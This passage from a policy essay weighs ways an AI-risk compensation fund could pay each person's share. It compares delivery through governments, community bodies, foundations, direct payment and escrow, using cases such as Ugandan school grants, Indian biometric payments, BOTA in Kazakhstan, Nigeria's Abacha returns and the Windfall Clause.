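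GiveDirectly restarted payments in February 2024 and promised to repay the families. Some had gone into debt expecting money that never came. It told reporters that it couldn't compensate families for such losses, according to The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*.

A fund that owes people money should do more for them than a charity might have to. If someone's share is stolen, the fund should repay it and cover at least the obvious costs of the delay. It also needs a complaints office whose staff don't work for whoever makes the payments, and it shouldn't assume that all is well in a remote village because it hasn't heard from anyone there. When someone says they weren't paid, the fund should have to prove that they were, because it is better placed to do so than they are to prove the opposite.

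### Losses on the way through a government

Reinikka and Svensson measured how much of a government grant reached Ugandan primary schools. The central government set a yearly sum per pupil for books, chalk and other supplies, and sent the money through district offices. In 1996 surveyors visited 250 schools and compared the schools' own records for the previous five years with what the government had released.

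On average, schools had received 13% of the grant. Most had received nothing, and even in 1995, the best year, only 22% arrived. District officials and politicians had taken most of the rest, apparently for allowances, political activities and favours to supporters. Reinikka and Svensson found no sign that the districts had moved the money to other public services. Schools in richer communities received more of their grant, presumably because their parents were better at demanding it.

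This is close to a worst case. Uganda's institutions were recovering from years of dictatorship and war, and few parents or teachers knew the grant existed. Teachers knew their salaries, so officials were more wary of withholding them. The government later began publishing the grants in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were getting more than 80% of their money. Economists disagree about how much of the improvement was due to the newspapers, because the government tightened supervision at the same time.

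Money can also leave the country before it reaches a district office. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, compared the timing of World Bank payments with changes in foreign bank deposits. Their sample was 22 countries that received World Bank aid worth more than 2% of national output each year. In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1% of its output, its residents' deposits in secretive financial centres such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands rose by 3.4%, but their deposits in places like Germany and France didn't rise.

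These secret deposits averaged 2.2% of a country's output, and 3.4% of that is about 0.075%, so around 7.5 cents of every dollar of aid seems to have gone into them. The rate was about 15% in the seven most dependent countries. In a wider group of 46 it was about 4%, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

Andersen and colleagues could not see who owned the deposits, so contractors might have been moving honest earnings abroad, though some of that money would then probably have gone to Frankfurt or London as well. The flows were also larger when the World Bank later judged a project unsatisfactory, but most differences of this kind were not statistically significant. The method misses money that people spent on houses and cars or hid behind a shell company, so the true loss could be higher.

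In earlier work on oil revenue, Andersen and other economists found a leakage rate of about 15% in countries with weak political institutions. Andersen and colleagues think aid may leak less because donors watch it. If an AI fund sent money to treasuries without conditions, the oil figure would probably be the better guide.

### Identity checks in two Indian states

India has tested whether paying people more directly reduces such losses. Its rural employment scheme guarantees each household 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials record who worked, and in the past they could overstate the work done and keep the extra wages.

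The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric payment cards for this scheme and for its pensions. Banks hired local people to check each recipient's fingerprints and hand over the cash in the village. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the government to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, got the new system.

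After two years, only about half of the payments in the chosen subdistricts used the cards. Even so, households there earned 24% more from the scheme, and the government spent no more than before. Leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, which implies a drop from about 31% to 18%. Workers also got their money sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that poor or vulnerable people lost access.

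Pensions had leaked far less than wages to begin with, and the same arithmetic implies that their leakage fell from about 6% to 3%. A likely reason for the low starting rate is that a pensioner is due the same amount every month and knows what it is, whereas wages depend on a record that an official writes. An equal share of an AI fund would be much more like the pension.

The new system cost about $4 million a year for the employment scheme and saved workers $38.5 million in leakage. Those figures imply that it handled roughly $300 million in wages, so it cost a little over 1% of that amount. At that rate, delivering $42 would cost about 60 cents, or perhaps a dollar counting only the payments that used the cards. However, Andhra Pradesh was already running the scheme and knew who its workers were.

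The same economists then studied subsidised food in Jharkhand, a poorer state, where the results were worse. Jharkhand had begun requiring people to prove their identity with Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, when collecting rations. In a randomised trial covering about 15 million recipients, the check by itself did not reduce leakage. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less food.

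The state later used the electronic records to cut deliveries to shops that should have had grain left over. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount genuine recipients got, because some shopkeepers had already sold that grain and passed the cut on to them. The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi questioned the finding on leakage, and Muralidharan and his co-authors defend it in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*.

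Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to nonexistent households. The Wire, citing the same study, reports that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households.

Similar technology helped in one state and hurt in the other, probably partly because Andhra Pradesh used it to get money to people, while Jharkhand also used it to save money. In a later review of this research, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend offline alternatives for people whom the machine rejects, and advise governments to put the recipient's experience ahead of savings. An AI fund could make it a rule to pay first and check later. If the reader can't recognise the worn fingertips of the girl's grandmother, the agent pays her anyway, and the fund risks losing at most $42.

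### $42 by three routes

These figures are good enough for a rough comparison of what would reach people if the fund paid governments, community bodies or individuals. If *c* is the delivery cost per person, *l* the share that leaks and *e* the share of people left out, the average amount that arrives is

(42.17 − *c*) × (1 − *l*) × (1 − *e*).

For governments, the example uses the 15% leakage rate from oil revenue and a delivery cost of $1. It assumes that governments leave out 10% of people, because a treasury that pays cash has the same trouble with lists of recipients as any other payer, and some people may live too far from a clinic. In the example, community bodies lose 19%, as the Indonesian road projects did when audits were certain. They cost $2 a person, including an audit, but leave out only 5% of people, because neighbours can identify one another without papers.

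Direct payment loses 3% to fraud. GiveDirectly reports losing about 1% or less in a year, and quotes a former head of counter-fraud at Oxfam who put the usual range for aid organisations at 2% to 5%. Direct payment also misses 10% of people, roughly the share without ID. Enrolling a person costs $20 and lasts ten years, and sending each year's payment costs another $2, so the average cost is $4 per person per year.

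| Route | Delivery cost | Leakage | Left out | Average that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $1 | 15% | 10% | $31.49 |
| Community body | $2 | 19% | 5% | $30.91 |
| Direct payment | $4 | 3% | 10% | $33.32 |

Direct payment comes first, but by less than $2. With so small a gap, changing any one of several assumptions could reverse the order:

| Assumption | Plausible range | Average that arrives on that route | Direct payment loses first place if the figure is |
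|---|---|---|---|
| Government leakage | 4% to 87% | $35.57 to $4.82 | below 10% |
| Community leakage | 5% to 28% | $36.25 to $27.48 | below 13% |
| Cost of direct payment | $1 to $22 | $35.94 to $17.61 | above $6 |
| People left out of direct payment | 2% to 20% | $36.28 to $29.62 | above 15% |
| Fraud in direct payment | 1% to 13% | $34.01 to $29.89 | above 8% |

Government leakage matters most because it varies so much. At the 7.5% found in the study of offshore deposits, governments would deliver more than direct payment would, but with the losses of Ugandan schools in the early 1990s, they would deliver less than $5. The better method may therefore differ by country. Norway's treasury could pass on its people's shares through the tax system for almost nothing, so there would be little reason to send agents round Oslo with fingerprint readers. In a country whose ministries lose a third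 of the money they handle, even fairly expensive direct payment would be better.

Delivery cost has the next widest range, and the fund has more control over it. The $22 in the table is the cost of enrolling people and paying them only once, which would use more than half of the money. Direct payment therefore makes much more sense as a regular dividend than as a single cheque. The fund could also save by paying each household's shares together, or by paying every three years, though people would then bear up to three years of risk before each payment.

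The average loss doesn't show how the loss is distributed. If a treasury loses 15% of the money and the loss is spread evenly, each person it reaches gets about $6 less than the full $42. If a direct scheme leaves out 10% of people, 830 million get nothing, which seems considerably worse than the average suggests because the claim belongs to each person. But the fund may still be able to pay them if it keeps their money and continues to look for them, whereas money diverted from a treasury to a Swiss account is harder to recover.

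### Alaska's dividend

A person can receive money every year without a legally enforceable right to it. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into an investment fund and has paid nearly every resident a dividend since 1982. A state law sets out a formula for the dividend, so for decades most Alaskans reasonably believed the state owed them that amount.

In 2016 oil prices were low and Alaska had a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, which cut each one from about $2,050 to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that dividends need a yearly appropriation, like other state spending, and that the governor can veto it. Since then the legislature has mostly paid less than the formula would give. The dividend for 2025 was $1,000, less than a third of the formula amount.

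Alaskans thus receive the dividend personally and decide how to spend it, but they have no enforceable claim to a particular amount. This is defensible because the state also has to pay for schools and police, and elected legislators are the right people to weigh those needs against the dividend. Alaskans who disagree can vote them out, and since almost every voter receives a dividend, legislators have been reluctant to abolish it.

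If the United States taxed its AI companies and sent a girl in Azerbaijan $42 a year, Congress could stop the payments whenever it needed the money. Unlike an Alaskan who receives the state's oil dividend, she has no vote in American elections, so she would need a stronger right to the money. This could be a treaty that fixed her share, or a trust that held company stock outside any government's budget and that a court would force to pay.

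### Cash or a clinic

Even if $42 reaches her, it might do more good if pooled with other people's payments. Her village of 500 would receive about $21,000 a year, which could employ a nurse, and Azerbaijan as a whole would receive about $420 million. Pooled money could also pay for things no family can buy with its own share, such as a flood barrier or a vaccination campaign.

People also buy too little of some things that would benefit them and their neighbours. The economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas offered mosquito nets to pregnant women at Kenyan clinics at different prices. Raising the price from zero to 60 cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points. Families with $42 per head could easily afford nets, but many probably wouldn't buy them. Free nets would protect more people, including neighbours, because fewer mosquitoes would carry malaria.

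This is a strong argument for some public goods in some places, but direct payment has to be compared with the goods people would actually get. In the worked example, direct payment delivers 79 cents of each dollar and a government delivers 75, so a public service only has to be about 6% more valuable than cash to be the better choice. Many services would easily be worth that much. The Ugandan grant was also meant for a public service, but only 13 cents of each dollar arrived, so the school supplies would have had to be worth about six times as much as cash to match direct payment.

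A government often should tax people to pay for nets, but a developer still owes the girl her money even if it could be better spent. If villagers try to pool their shares to hire a nurse instead, some will leave it to others to contribute, so the village may end up with less than everyone would like. The fund could offset part of this by matching what villagers put towards a shared project.

For most people in rich countries, the choice hardly matters. A Norwegian could spend the $42 on lunch, and many wouldn't bother to collect it. They have the same claim to the money as the girl, but a sensible scheme would let them give it to a charity or their treasury with one click.

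### Governments that block or tax the payments

Direct payment can't avoid governments. Kenya and Thailand stopped World's scanning within their borders, and a government that dislikes a foreign fund could stop the fund's agents from working there. Mobile-money services need licences, and central banks can freeze transfers from abroad. A fund will therefore have to negotiate with nearly every state, including those that would have preferred to receive the money themselves.

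A government can also allow the payments and then tax them. Ghana introduced a 1.5% levy on electronic transfers in 2022 and abolished it in 2025, after years of public anger. Such a levy would take 63 cents from a $42 payment, far less than most of the losses in the worked example. A government could take back the full amount by cutting a family's other benefits by $42 per person, which would be harder to see.

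The fund could make tax exemption a condition of paying, but it shouldn't always insist on it. If Azerbaijan's parliament taxes everyone's income, there is no special reason to exempt these payments. A tax at least leaves a record. The girl's father would know that his family was due $42 for each member and that the state took some of it, which is more than the Ugandan parents knew about their school grants. But if the government took everything, the fund would just be paying the treasury slowly and at high cost, and it might do better to hold each person's share until the government changed its mind.

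### Does bypassing the state weaken it?

Critics of direct aid worry that a poor country's ministries never improve if foreigners do their work for them, because the foreign agency hires away the best accountants and people start to expect help from abroad and stop asking anything of their own government. Over a few decades, recipients could lose far more this way than if their government wasted or stole some of the money, because only a state can provide courts, police and most roads.

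Paying people directly doesn't require a fund to have its own agents in every district, though the worry has some force against a fund that does. In Andhra Pradesh, the state government ran the programme and banks hired the agents, while the money belonged to named recipients. Muralidharan and colleagues treat the cards as an investment in the state's own capacity, and the gains appeared within two years. An AI fund could likewise pay for birth registration and payment agents that a ministry would keep using to pay pensions.

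Cash may also make people demand more of their government, since they may guard money they have paid in tax more closely than revenue they never held. The political scientist Laura Paler tested this in an Indonesian district. She led some participants to think of the local budget as their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought of it as their taxes were more willing to monitor the government. A short experiment with one district budget is modest evidence about what a yearly dividend would do to a country, but it gives some support to an old proposal that oil states pay their oil revenue to citizens and tax part of it back.

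Building the system through the state would give a ministry an up-to-date list of everyone in the country, with their phone numbers and perhaps their fingerprints. The fund would first need good reason to think that the ministry wanted the list for pensions and not for finding its critics.

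## People whose government does not answer to them

Such reassurance would be hard to get in Azerbaijan. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries every year, gives it 6 points out of 100 in *Azerbaijan* (2026), with none of the 40 available for political rights. The country scores zero for free media, independent courts, safeguards against corruption and openness in government. Azerbaijani courts recently sentenced two academics to 15 and 18 years in prison for treason, on charges that Freedom House calls fabricated.

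The girl's $122 is part of about $1.2 billion that a $1 trillion fund would owe to Azerbaijanis. If the fund pays the treasury, it strengthens the officials who jail critics, and they may keep the money. If it refuses to pay, the girl loses her share because of a government she had no part in choosing. The company that endangered her might also keep the $1.2 billion, which would give every payer a financial reason to find governments unfit. So payers should have to hand over each country's share before the fund decides whether to pay its government.

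### An oil fund with published accounts

Azerbaijan's government already handles much larger sums. The country's oil fund, SOFAZ, held $73.5 billion at the end of 2025 and transferred 14.5 billion manats (about $8.5 billion) to the state budget that year (SOFAZ, 2026). Khalafov, in *Natural Resource Fund (NRF) in a Developing Society*, considers the fund arguably the most transparent institution in the country. It publishes full annual reports, international firms audit its accounts, and one index of state investment funds ranks it above every other fund outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

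But Azerbaijan's president appoints the head of the State Oil Fund and its seven-member supervisory board, which has six members from the government, one from parliament and none from civil society. The president also approves the fund's budget by decree, and issued the decree for 2026 on 29 December, as Sia.az's *Azerbaijan's Accounts Chamber on State Oil Fund's budget for 2026* reports. Between 2003 and 2023 the fund transferred $125.1 billion to the state budget, where the money is much harder for outsiders to follow.

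Khalafov thinks the published figures do some good, because the government would be embarrassed to drain a fund whose growth it boasts about. But he warns against mistaking this for accountability. In 2017 Azerbaijan left an international scheme for publishing oil and mining revenues after being suspended over its treatment of campaign groups.

If compensation for AI risk were paid through the same route, the girl's father could read online that $1.2 billion had arrived. But he would have no good way to find out whether it had paid for schools or riot shields, and no safe way to complain.

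### Wenar's conditions for acting in a people's name

Leif Wenar's argument in *Blood Oil* (2016) about what rulers may sell also bears on what compensation they may collect. If an armed gang seizes a petrol station, people who buy petrol from the gang don't rightfully own it, because the gang had no right to sell it. But if the gang seizes a whole country's oil wells, other countries generally treat its sales as valid. Wenar thinks this rule rewards force, funds dictatorships and gives rebels a reason to fight over oilfields.

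His alternative starts from the principle that a country's resources belong to its people. Most governments have already accepted something like it, since the two main UN human rights treaties declare that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. A government may sell the oil for the people, as a manager may sell an owner's goods, but only if the people have authorised it. They can't authorise sales that they don't know about or can't safely object to.

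Wenar therefore sets some minimum conditions. Citizens must be able to find out, at least roughly, who gets the money and where it goes. They must be able to discuss this among themselves without fear, and to form opinions without extreme manipulation by the state. They must be able to protest without risking prison or violence, and if most of them strongly object, the government must respond within a reasonable time. A country could probably meet these conditions without being a full democracy. Azerbaijan partly meets the first condition through its oil fund, but it fails the rest badly.

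Wenar wants democracies to stop buying oil from rulers who fail to meet the conditions. Since other countries might keep buying, he also proposes a Clean Hands Trust. If China bought $3 billion of oil from a disqualified regime, for example, the United States could put tariffs on Chinese goods until it had raised $3 billion. It would hold this money in trust for the people whose oil China had bought, and release it once they had a government that met the conditions.

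Critics have attacked both the principle and the plan. The political theorist Chris Armstrong, among others, doubts that a people has such a strong claim to whatever lies under its territory. Some critics expect the tariffs to break trade rules and provoke retaliation. Others expect the boycott to impoverish the people it is meant to help while the ruler sells his oil elsewhere at a discount. It is also debatable whether silence counts as authorisation, even when people are free to speak.

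The first two objections have little force against a similar trust for AI compensation. The girl's claim comes from the danger to her life, so it doesn't depend on who owns the resources under the ground, and a fund could collect from developers without taxing anybody's exports. The objection about harm is more serious. An oil importer that refuses to deal with a dictator is declining to buy something, but a fund that refuses to pay the girl is withholding money it already owes her. Wenar's conditions are therefore a good reason not to pay her government, but a much weaker reason to delay paying her.

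### A foundation in Kazakhstan

In 2007 American prosecutors sought to confiscate $84 million in a frozen Swiss bank account. They alleged that it came from unlawful payments over oil deals to senior Kazakh officials, including the president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. He was still in office, and his government said the money was its property. Kazakhstan, Switzerland and the United States eventually agreed to spend it, with interest, on poor children and young people through a new charity, the BOTA Foundation. *Achieving Development Impact with an Inclusive Asset-Return Model* (Balasubramanian and Pacheco, 2015) gives two reasons for creating a new charity: no Kazakh charity had the systems to manage over $100 million, and the government could easily have closed an existing one and taken its funds.

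The foundation was meant to keep the money away from the Kazakh government, and the agreement required it to be independent of that government. Five of its seven trustees were Kazakh citizens from outside government, and the United States and Switzerland appointed the other two. According to the World Bank's *Final Supervision Report of the BOTA Program* (2015), the three governments nominated and vetted the five citizens and vetoed some candidates. They also had to approve the foundation's plans before it received each instalment, so Kazakhstan's government still had a say over the foundation.

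BOTA gave cash to 154,241 people and scholarships to 841 students, and made 632 grants to charities. IREX's *The BOTA Foundation* (2015), the final report by the American organisation that managed it, puts total spending at about $116 million, of which 68% was paid out as cash, scholarships and grants. Delivering each dollar cost another 46 cents. Only 8% of spending was paid out in 2009, when the programme was starting, but the share had reached 79% by 2013. The World Bank attributes part of the overhead to working outside government, because BOTA had to build its own recipient lists and payment system.

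At BOTA's average cost, about $83 of the girl's $122 would reach her. But BOTA spent much of that cost on choosing whom to help and running projects, which a fund that owed everyone the same amount wouldn't need to do.

Some BOTA staff in one region invented households and took about $171,000 before colleagues reported them. The foundation recovered all the money. Families spent the cash on real needs, but the payments were too small and too brief to have much effect on poverty. The founding agreement had envisaged a lasting institution, but none of the three governments supported the trustees' plans for one, and BOTA closed in 2014. Kazakhstan's labour ministry then borrowed parts of its design for a national cash programme.

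Nobody had asked the Kazakh public how to use the money, and people without young or needy relatives got little from it. Spending the money this way was defensible when an equal split would have given each person about $7, but it would be harder to defend if $122 already belonged to each person.

In 2012 Switzerland agreed to return another $48.8 million to Kazakhstan. CHRI, the Corruption and Human Rights Initiative, reports that this time Switzerland rejected a BOTA-style foundation and that Kazakh state agencies managed the money under World Bank supervision. *World Bank Oversight of Asset Return* (Summers and Dorman, 2019) describes a youth programme that the money paid for. IREX applied to run it but lost to three Kazakh organisations with close links to the ruling party, the leading one headed by the president's daughter. Researchers later found signs of inflated contracts and spending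 on government propaganda, though a local audit reported no irregularities. The arrangement was simpler and cheaper than a foundation, but it gave the ruling family's associates access to the money again.

### Nigeria's stolen money, returned twice

General Sani Abacha, who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, hid a fortune abroad. Switzerland returned about $500 million of it directly to Nigeria's budget in 2005 and 2006. The World Bank only studied the spending afterwards. Monitors visited 51 of the projects the money had supposedly supported and learned that about a fifth had been finished before 2004, before any of it arrived. Because the government had mixed the money with its other revenue, nobody could say exactly where it went. By one estimate, up to $200 million was misappropriated.

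A Swiss court made World Bank monitoring a condition of returning the next $321 million to Nigeria (World Bank, 2017). Nigeria's government kept control of the money, so nobody had to choose trustees, and it asked to use the money for cash payments to poor households. The agreement also gave Nigerian campaign groups a formal part in the monitoring. According to Transparency International's *Returning Nigerians’ stolen millions*, the Africa Network for Environment and Economic Justice (ANEEJ), which led these groups, still called the deal a "forced choice" because the Bank could monitor the money effectively only if it went through an existing programme.

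The results were much better. ANEEJ's *MANTRA Project Final Report* (2023) records that $335.9 million, including interest, went to about 1.94 million people, an average of $173 each, in instalments of 10,000 naira every two months. ANEEJ and its partners tracked the money from the central bank and sent more than 1,400 monitors to talk to recipients. In one round they surveyed 43,152 people, about 13% of everyone paid. Britain's main grant for this work was £689,000 and Switzerland later added $50,000, so the monitoring cost around 0.3% of the money tracked. That figure excludes the cost of delivering the payments and the World Bank's charges.

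The money often came late. Recipients in four states got nothing between December 2019 and April 2022, and most then received a lump sum for the first eight months of 2020. Because prices had risen, it bought roughly a quarter less. In one state, some people said officials had kept 500 to 1,000 naira of each payment. The state's cash transfer office was still investigating, and other reports suggested some recipients had chosen to pay such sums into cooperatives.

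In 2022, Nigeria passed a law on recovered assets that ANEEJ had campaigned for. But in January 2024, after the Abacha money had run out, the president suspended the minister responsible for payments to the poor over a transfer of 585 million naira to a private bank account. The monitoring seems to have protected the Abacha money but done little to protect later funds.

It also depended on Nigeria's fairly open politics. Summers and Dorman conclude that independent monitoring works only where people can criticise the government freely. Azerbaijan scores zero for the freedom of groups that work on human rights and government. A monitor who found that villagers there hadn't been paid might go to prison for publishing that.

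### Afghanistan's reserves in Switzerland

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank had on deposit in New York. In 2022 the United States set aside half of the money while families of victims of the September 11 attacks pursued claims in court, and moved the other $3.5 billion to a new foundation in Geneva, the Fund for the Afghan People.

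The foundation's four original trustees were an American official, a Swiss official and two Afghan economists whom the American government had chosen, one of them a former finance minister. Neither the Taliban nor ordinary Afghans had a say in the choice. The trustees may spend money to stabilise the economy, for example on electricity imports or debts to international lenders, but only if all of them agree. In the long run they are supposed to return the money to the central bank. Among other conditions, the United States requires the bank to show that it is free from political interference and has proper controls against money laundering.

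By 2025 the foundation had paid out nothing for Afghans, although about half of Afghanistan's population needed humanitarian aid. Interest had far exceeded its running costs, and its holdings had grown to about $4 billion, or roughly $90 per Afghan.

There are respectable reasons for this. A central bank's reserves support the currency, and handing them out would use them up. The Taliban may also never meet the conditions, in which case returning the money would mean giving it to them. But the trustees have no deadline and need unanimity, so one doubtful trustee can keep the money in Geneva indefinitely. The foundation has been excellent at preventing theft, but that did not help any Afghan who died of hunger in 2023.

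### Oil-for-food

The United Nations failed to keep Saddam Hussein's government from profiting from its oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil despite international sanctions and spent most of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The UN account that funded the awards to victims of the Kuwait invasion was part of this programme. The Iraqi government couldn't draw on the account, but it had insisted on choosing who bought the oil and who supplied the goods, and the UN had agreed out of respect for Iraq's sovereignty.

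That concession was enough for Iraq to take kickbacks. A company selling Iraq lorries worth $1 million could bill the UN account for $1.1 million and secretly pay the extra $100,000 to an Iraqi ministry. Oil buyers paid secret surcharges, often in return for a good price. An inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, reported in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in these ways from more than 2,000 companies. Iraq made several times as much by smuggling oil outside the programme, and members of the Security Council knew about some of this smuggling. Those members had examined contracts closely for goods with military uses but did little to check for inflated prices.

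The stolen $1.8 billion was under 3% of the $64 billion in oil sales, a smaller share than many ordinary aid programmes lose. Rations reached most Iraqis. So the programme was reasonably successful at feeding people, and UN administration cost 2.2% of the oil money. Its failure was that the stolen money went to the ruler whom the sanctions were supposed to weaken. He could also reward foreign friends with cheap oil, and Iraqis relied on his officials for their rations.

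The programme ended after the American-led invasion of 2003, and much of the remaining money passed to a fund controlled by the occupation authority, which Iraqis couldn't vote out either. An American inspector general later found that the authority had not properly tracked $8.8 billion it gave to Iraqi ministries.

### Four ways to handle the girl's share

These cases suggest how four arrangements would work for her:

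| Arrangement | Consent of the people | Cost | Access to the country | Outsiders' power to choose for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional payment to the government | Only through rulers they can't remove | Low, though honest monitoring may be impossible | Easiest, because the government wants the money | Moderate: they set the conditions |
| Independent foundation | Through trustees whom others pick | High: BOTA spent 46 cents per dollar delivered | Needs the government to tolerate it | High: they choose the projects and whom to help |
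| Direct payment | Each person can take or refuse the money | About $20 of a single $122 payment | Needs banks, licences and safe agents | Low: they set only the amount and the rules |
| Escrow | None until somebody releases the money | Low in fees, but people may die waiting | None needed until release | High: they decide when anyone gets paid |

Escrow here means that a third party holds the money until it can safely reach the person to whom the fund owes it.

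I would rule out conditional payment for Azerbaijan unless the government let monitors question recipients freely. Conditional payment worked in Nigeria because campaigners could publish what they found. Written conditions alone would add little, and the second return of assets to Kazakhstan had many of them.

A foundation is better at keeping officials away from the money, but its trustees don't answer to the girl any more than her government does, and they have to decide what she needs. Foundations make more sense for a group's claim, such as one to keep a village language alive, because somebody has to run the school.

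Direct payment leaves the least for outsiders to decide, but some of the money can still reach the rulers. Azerbaijan charges 18% value-added tax, so if the girl's family spent her $122 in shops, up to about $19 would go to the state. Foreign money also gives a government hard currency. In the three years after the Taliban takeover, the UN flew about $2.9 billion in cash into Afghanistan for aid work. Part of it reached the Taliban-run central bank as people exchanged dollars for local money.

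This is a tolerable price for getting the other $103 to the girl's family. The tax may also give the government a reason to let the fund operate, since it would collect as much as $190 million if it let everyone be paid and nothing if it blocked the fund. If the government demanded to run the programme or see which critics had enrolled, the fund should refuse and hold the shares in escrow.

Some people hope escrow will also encourage reform. Summers and Dorman report a proposal by Uzbek activists to return large sums to the state only after it strengthens the courts, fights corruption and frees campaign groups. That might work on a poor government that badly needs the money. Azerbaijan's share of a $1 trillion fund would be less than 2% of what its oil fund already holds, so its president could easily do without it, but the girl's family would miss their share more. Transparency France's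 *Handbook for asset restitution* (2022) lists as a misconception the idea that stolen assets can't be returned before a change of regime.

### Who decides which governments qualify

Governments that fail such tests will object that foreigners have no right to judge them. They have some grounds, because outsiders who say they are holding something in trust for a people have often meant to keep it. After the First World War, for example, the League of Nations placed what is now Namibia under South African rule, as part of a system it called a "sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa stayed for seventy years and imposed apartheid there.

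The objection applies much more strongly to a foundation that decides what Kazakh children need, or to trustees who hold a country's reserves, than to a fund that pays the girl her own $122. The foundation and the trustees make decisions that normally belong to a government. The fund makes no such decision, and Azerbaijan's parliament can still tax the payment, regulate the bank that delivers it and spend its own budget as it likes. Sovereignty may entitle a government to keep the fund's agents out, but it doesn't make the girl's money the government's property.

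Somebody would still have to decide which treasuries could receive their people's shares. Developers and their home governments would be tempted to reward allies, and a vote in the UN General Assembly would let unaccountable governments judge one another. Wenar suggested relying on independent ratings like Freedom House's, which already exist and cover every country. But these ratings measure more than a fund would need. Azerbaijan earned two points for political rights and lost both on a question about deliberately changing a territory's ethnic make-up, presumably because almost all the ethnic Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh fled after it took the region in 2023. That deduction may be fair, but it doesn't show whether a payment would reach a village.

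A cut-off based on such ratings would also exclude roughly two-fifths of humanity, including nearly everyone in China, because they live in countries rated "not free". Their shares of a $1 trillion fund would come to about $400 billion. China would be very unlikely to let its AI developers contribute to a scheme in which an organisation in Washington had declared its treasury unfit.

A narrower test seems more workable. The fund could check whether people in every country, rich or poor, can find out what they are due, tell independent surveyors whether they received it, and complain without being imprisoned. An expert panel with no ties to the payers could apply the test, publish its reasons and hear appeals. The test would leave out whether people can remove their government, which matters a great deal for deciding who may give up their claims but less for whether they receive their $122.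 An autocracy with honest administrators might therefore pass, while a democracy whose ministries lost the money would fail, and its government could not blame prejudice against its political system.

### Rules for holding the money

Escrow would still be needed for people who couldn't be paid safely. The fund should keep a separate balance for each person, so that a future government couldn't claim the whole sum. If someone dies before being paid, their balance should pass to their heirs, since about 6% of today's Azerbaijanis, for example, would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year wait.

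The Afghan foundation acts only if every trustee agrees. An AI fund should instead require its trustees to pay after two or three years unless they convince a court that the money would be stolen or would endanger recipients. They would have to renew that case every year. In the meantime, they should pay anyone they can reach, such as Azerbaijanis living in Turkey or Germany. Where a government tolerates UN agencies but not the fund, those agencies could deliver the money, much as they did for stateless people after the Gulf War.

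Choosing the trustees is harder, because Azerbaijanis can't freely elect them. Emigrants could vote for some, but they may have lost touch with the villages, and exiled politicians might use the posts to fight the government. Drawing some trustees by lot from people who have enrolled abroad would limit campaigning, but would also select people who know little about finance. Neither method would let the girl choose the trustees. She should at least be able to sue them, through a lawyer outside Azerbaijan, in the country that holds the money. The fund would have to pay for the lawyer, since no one would bring a case over $122.

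## How proposals for sharing AI wealth choose their recipients

Every plan for sharing AI wealth has to specify recipients, though few include rules for trustees. Most plans are based on the argument that companies built AI from knowledge that belongs to everybody or the argument that AI will take people's jobs, and hardly any are based on the danger AI poses.

A plan's purpose affects who gets the money. A plan to compensate people for lost jobs or for their training data would give little or nothing to a retired fisherman in northern Norway who has never posted anything online. But he is as likely as a programmer in California to die in an AI catastrophe. A plan's recipients can therefore be sensible for its purpose without including most of the people who have a claim for being put at risk.

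### A promise to give away profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out an early and influential plan for sharing AI wealth. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn helped write both this paper and the one that named the Risk Compensation Principle.

Under the plan, an AI company would sign a contract now, while enormous profits are still unlikely, and promise to give away part of them if they ever came. In the illustrative version, it would owe nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at $128 trillion, a company that made $1.28 trillion in a year would owe about $11.5 billion, or $1.40 for each person in the world. It would have to make about $6.2 trillion in a year to owe $1 trillion.

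The company would sign the contract with a separate body, the distributor, which would receive the money and could sue for it. The distributor would therefore be the legal claim-holder, and the girl in Azerbaijan would depend on its rules. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that people might elect some of the distributor's decision-makers or challenge them in court. They also suggest giving the company some influence over the spending to make signing more attractive, which is reasonable if the company is donating the money but not if it owes it.

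O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several possible distributors. One is a fund whose experts would make grants to whatever improved human welfare most, which would probably mean spending most of the money in poorer countries. Another is a trust with all living people, or perhaps all adults, as equal beneficiaries. A third body would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's development goals. Only the trust would make individuals owners, and if it admitted only adults, children would have to wait until adulthood. O'Keefe and colleagues foresee complaints from people who get nothing, and suggest guaranteeing each country an amount, possibly in proportion to its population. They leave open whether states should get equal shares and whether poor ones should get more.

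The clause's proponents are mainly concerned about unemployment and inequality, though they also hope it would compensate some of the people whom AI companies harm. Profit is a poor guide to that harm, since a careful company that grew rich would owe far more than a reckless one that earned little, which would owe nothing.

As of December 2026, no leading developer is known to have signed such a clause. Yelizarova thinks the original version is probably inadequate now, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits to stay below the threshold.

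### A dividend for every person

The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on earth. The institute is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but it justified the fund as a response to mass unemployment. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit, and the trust has since acquired its own organisation.

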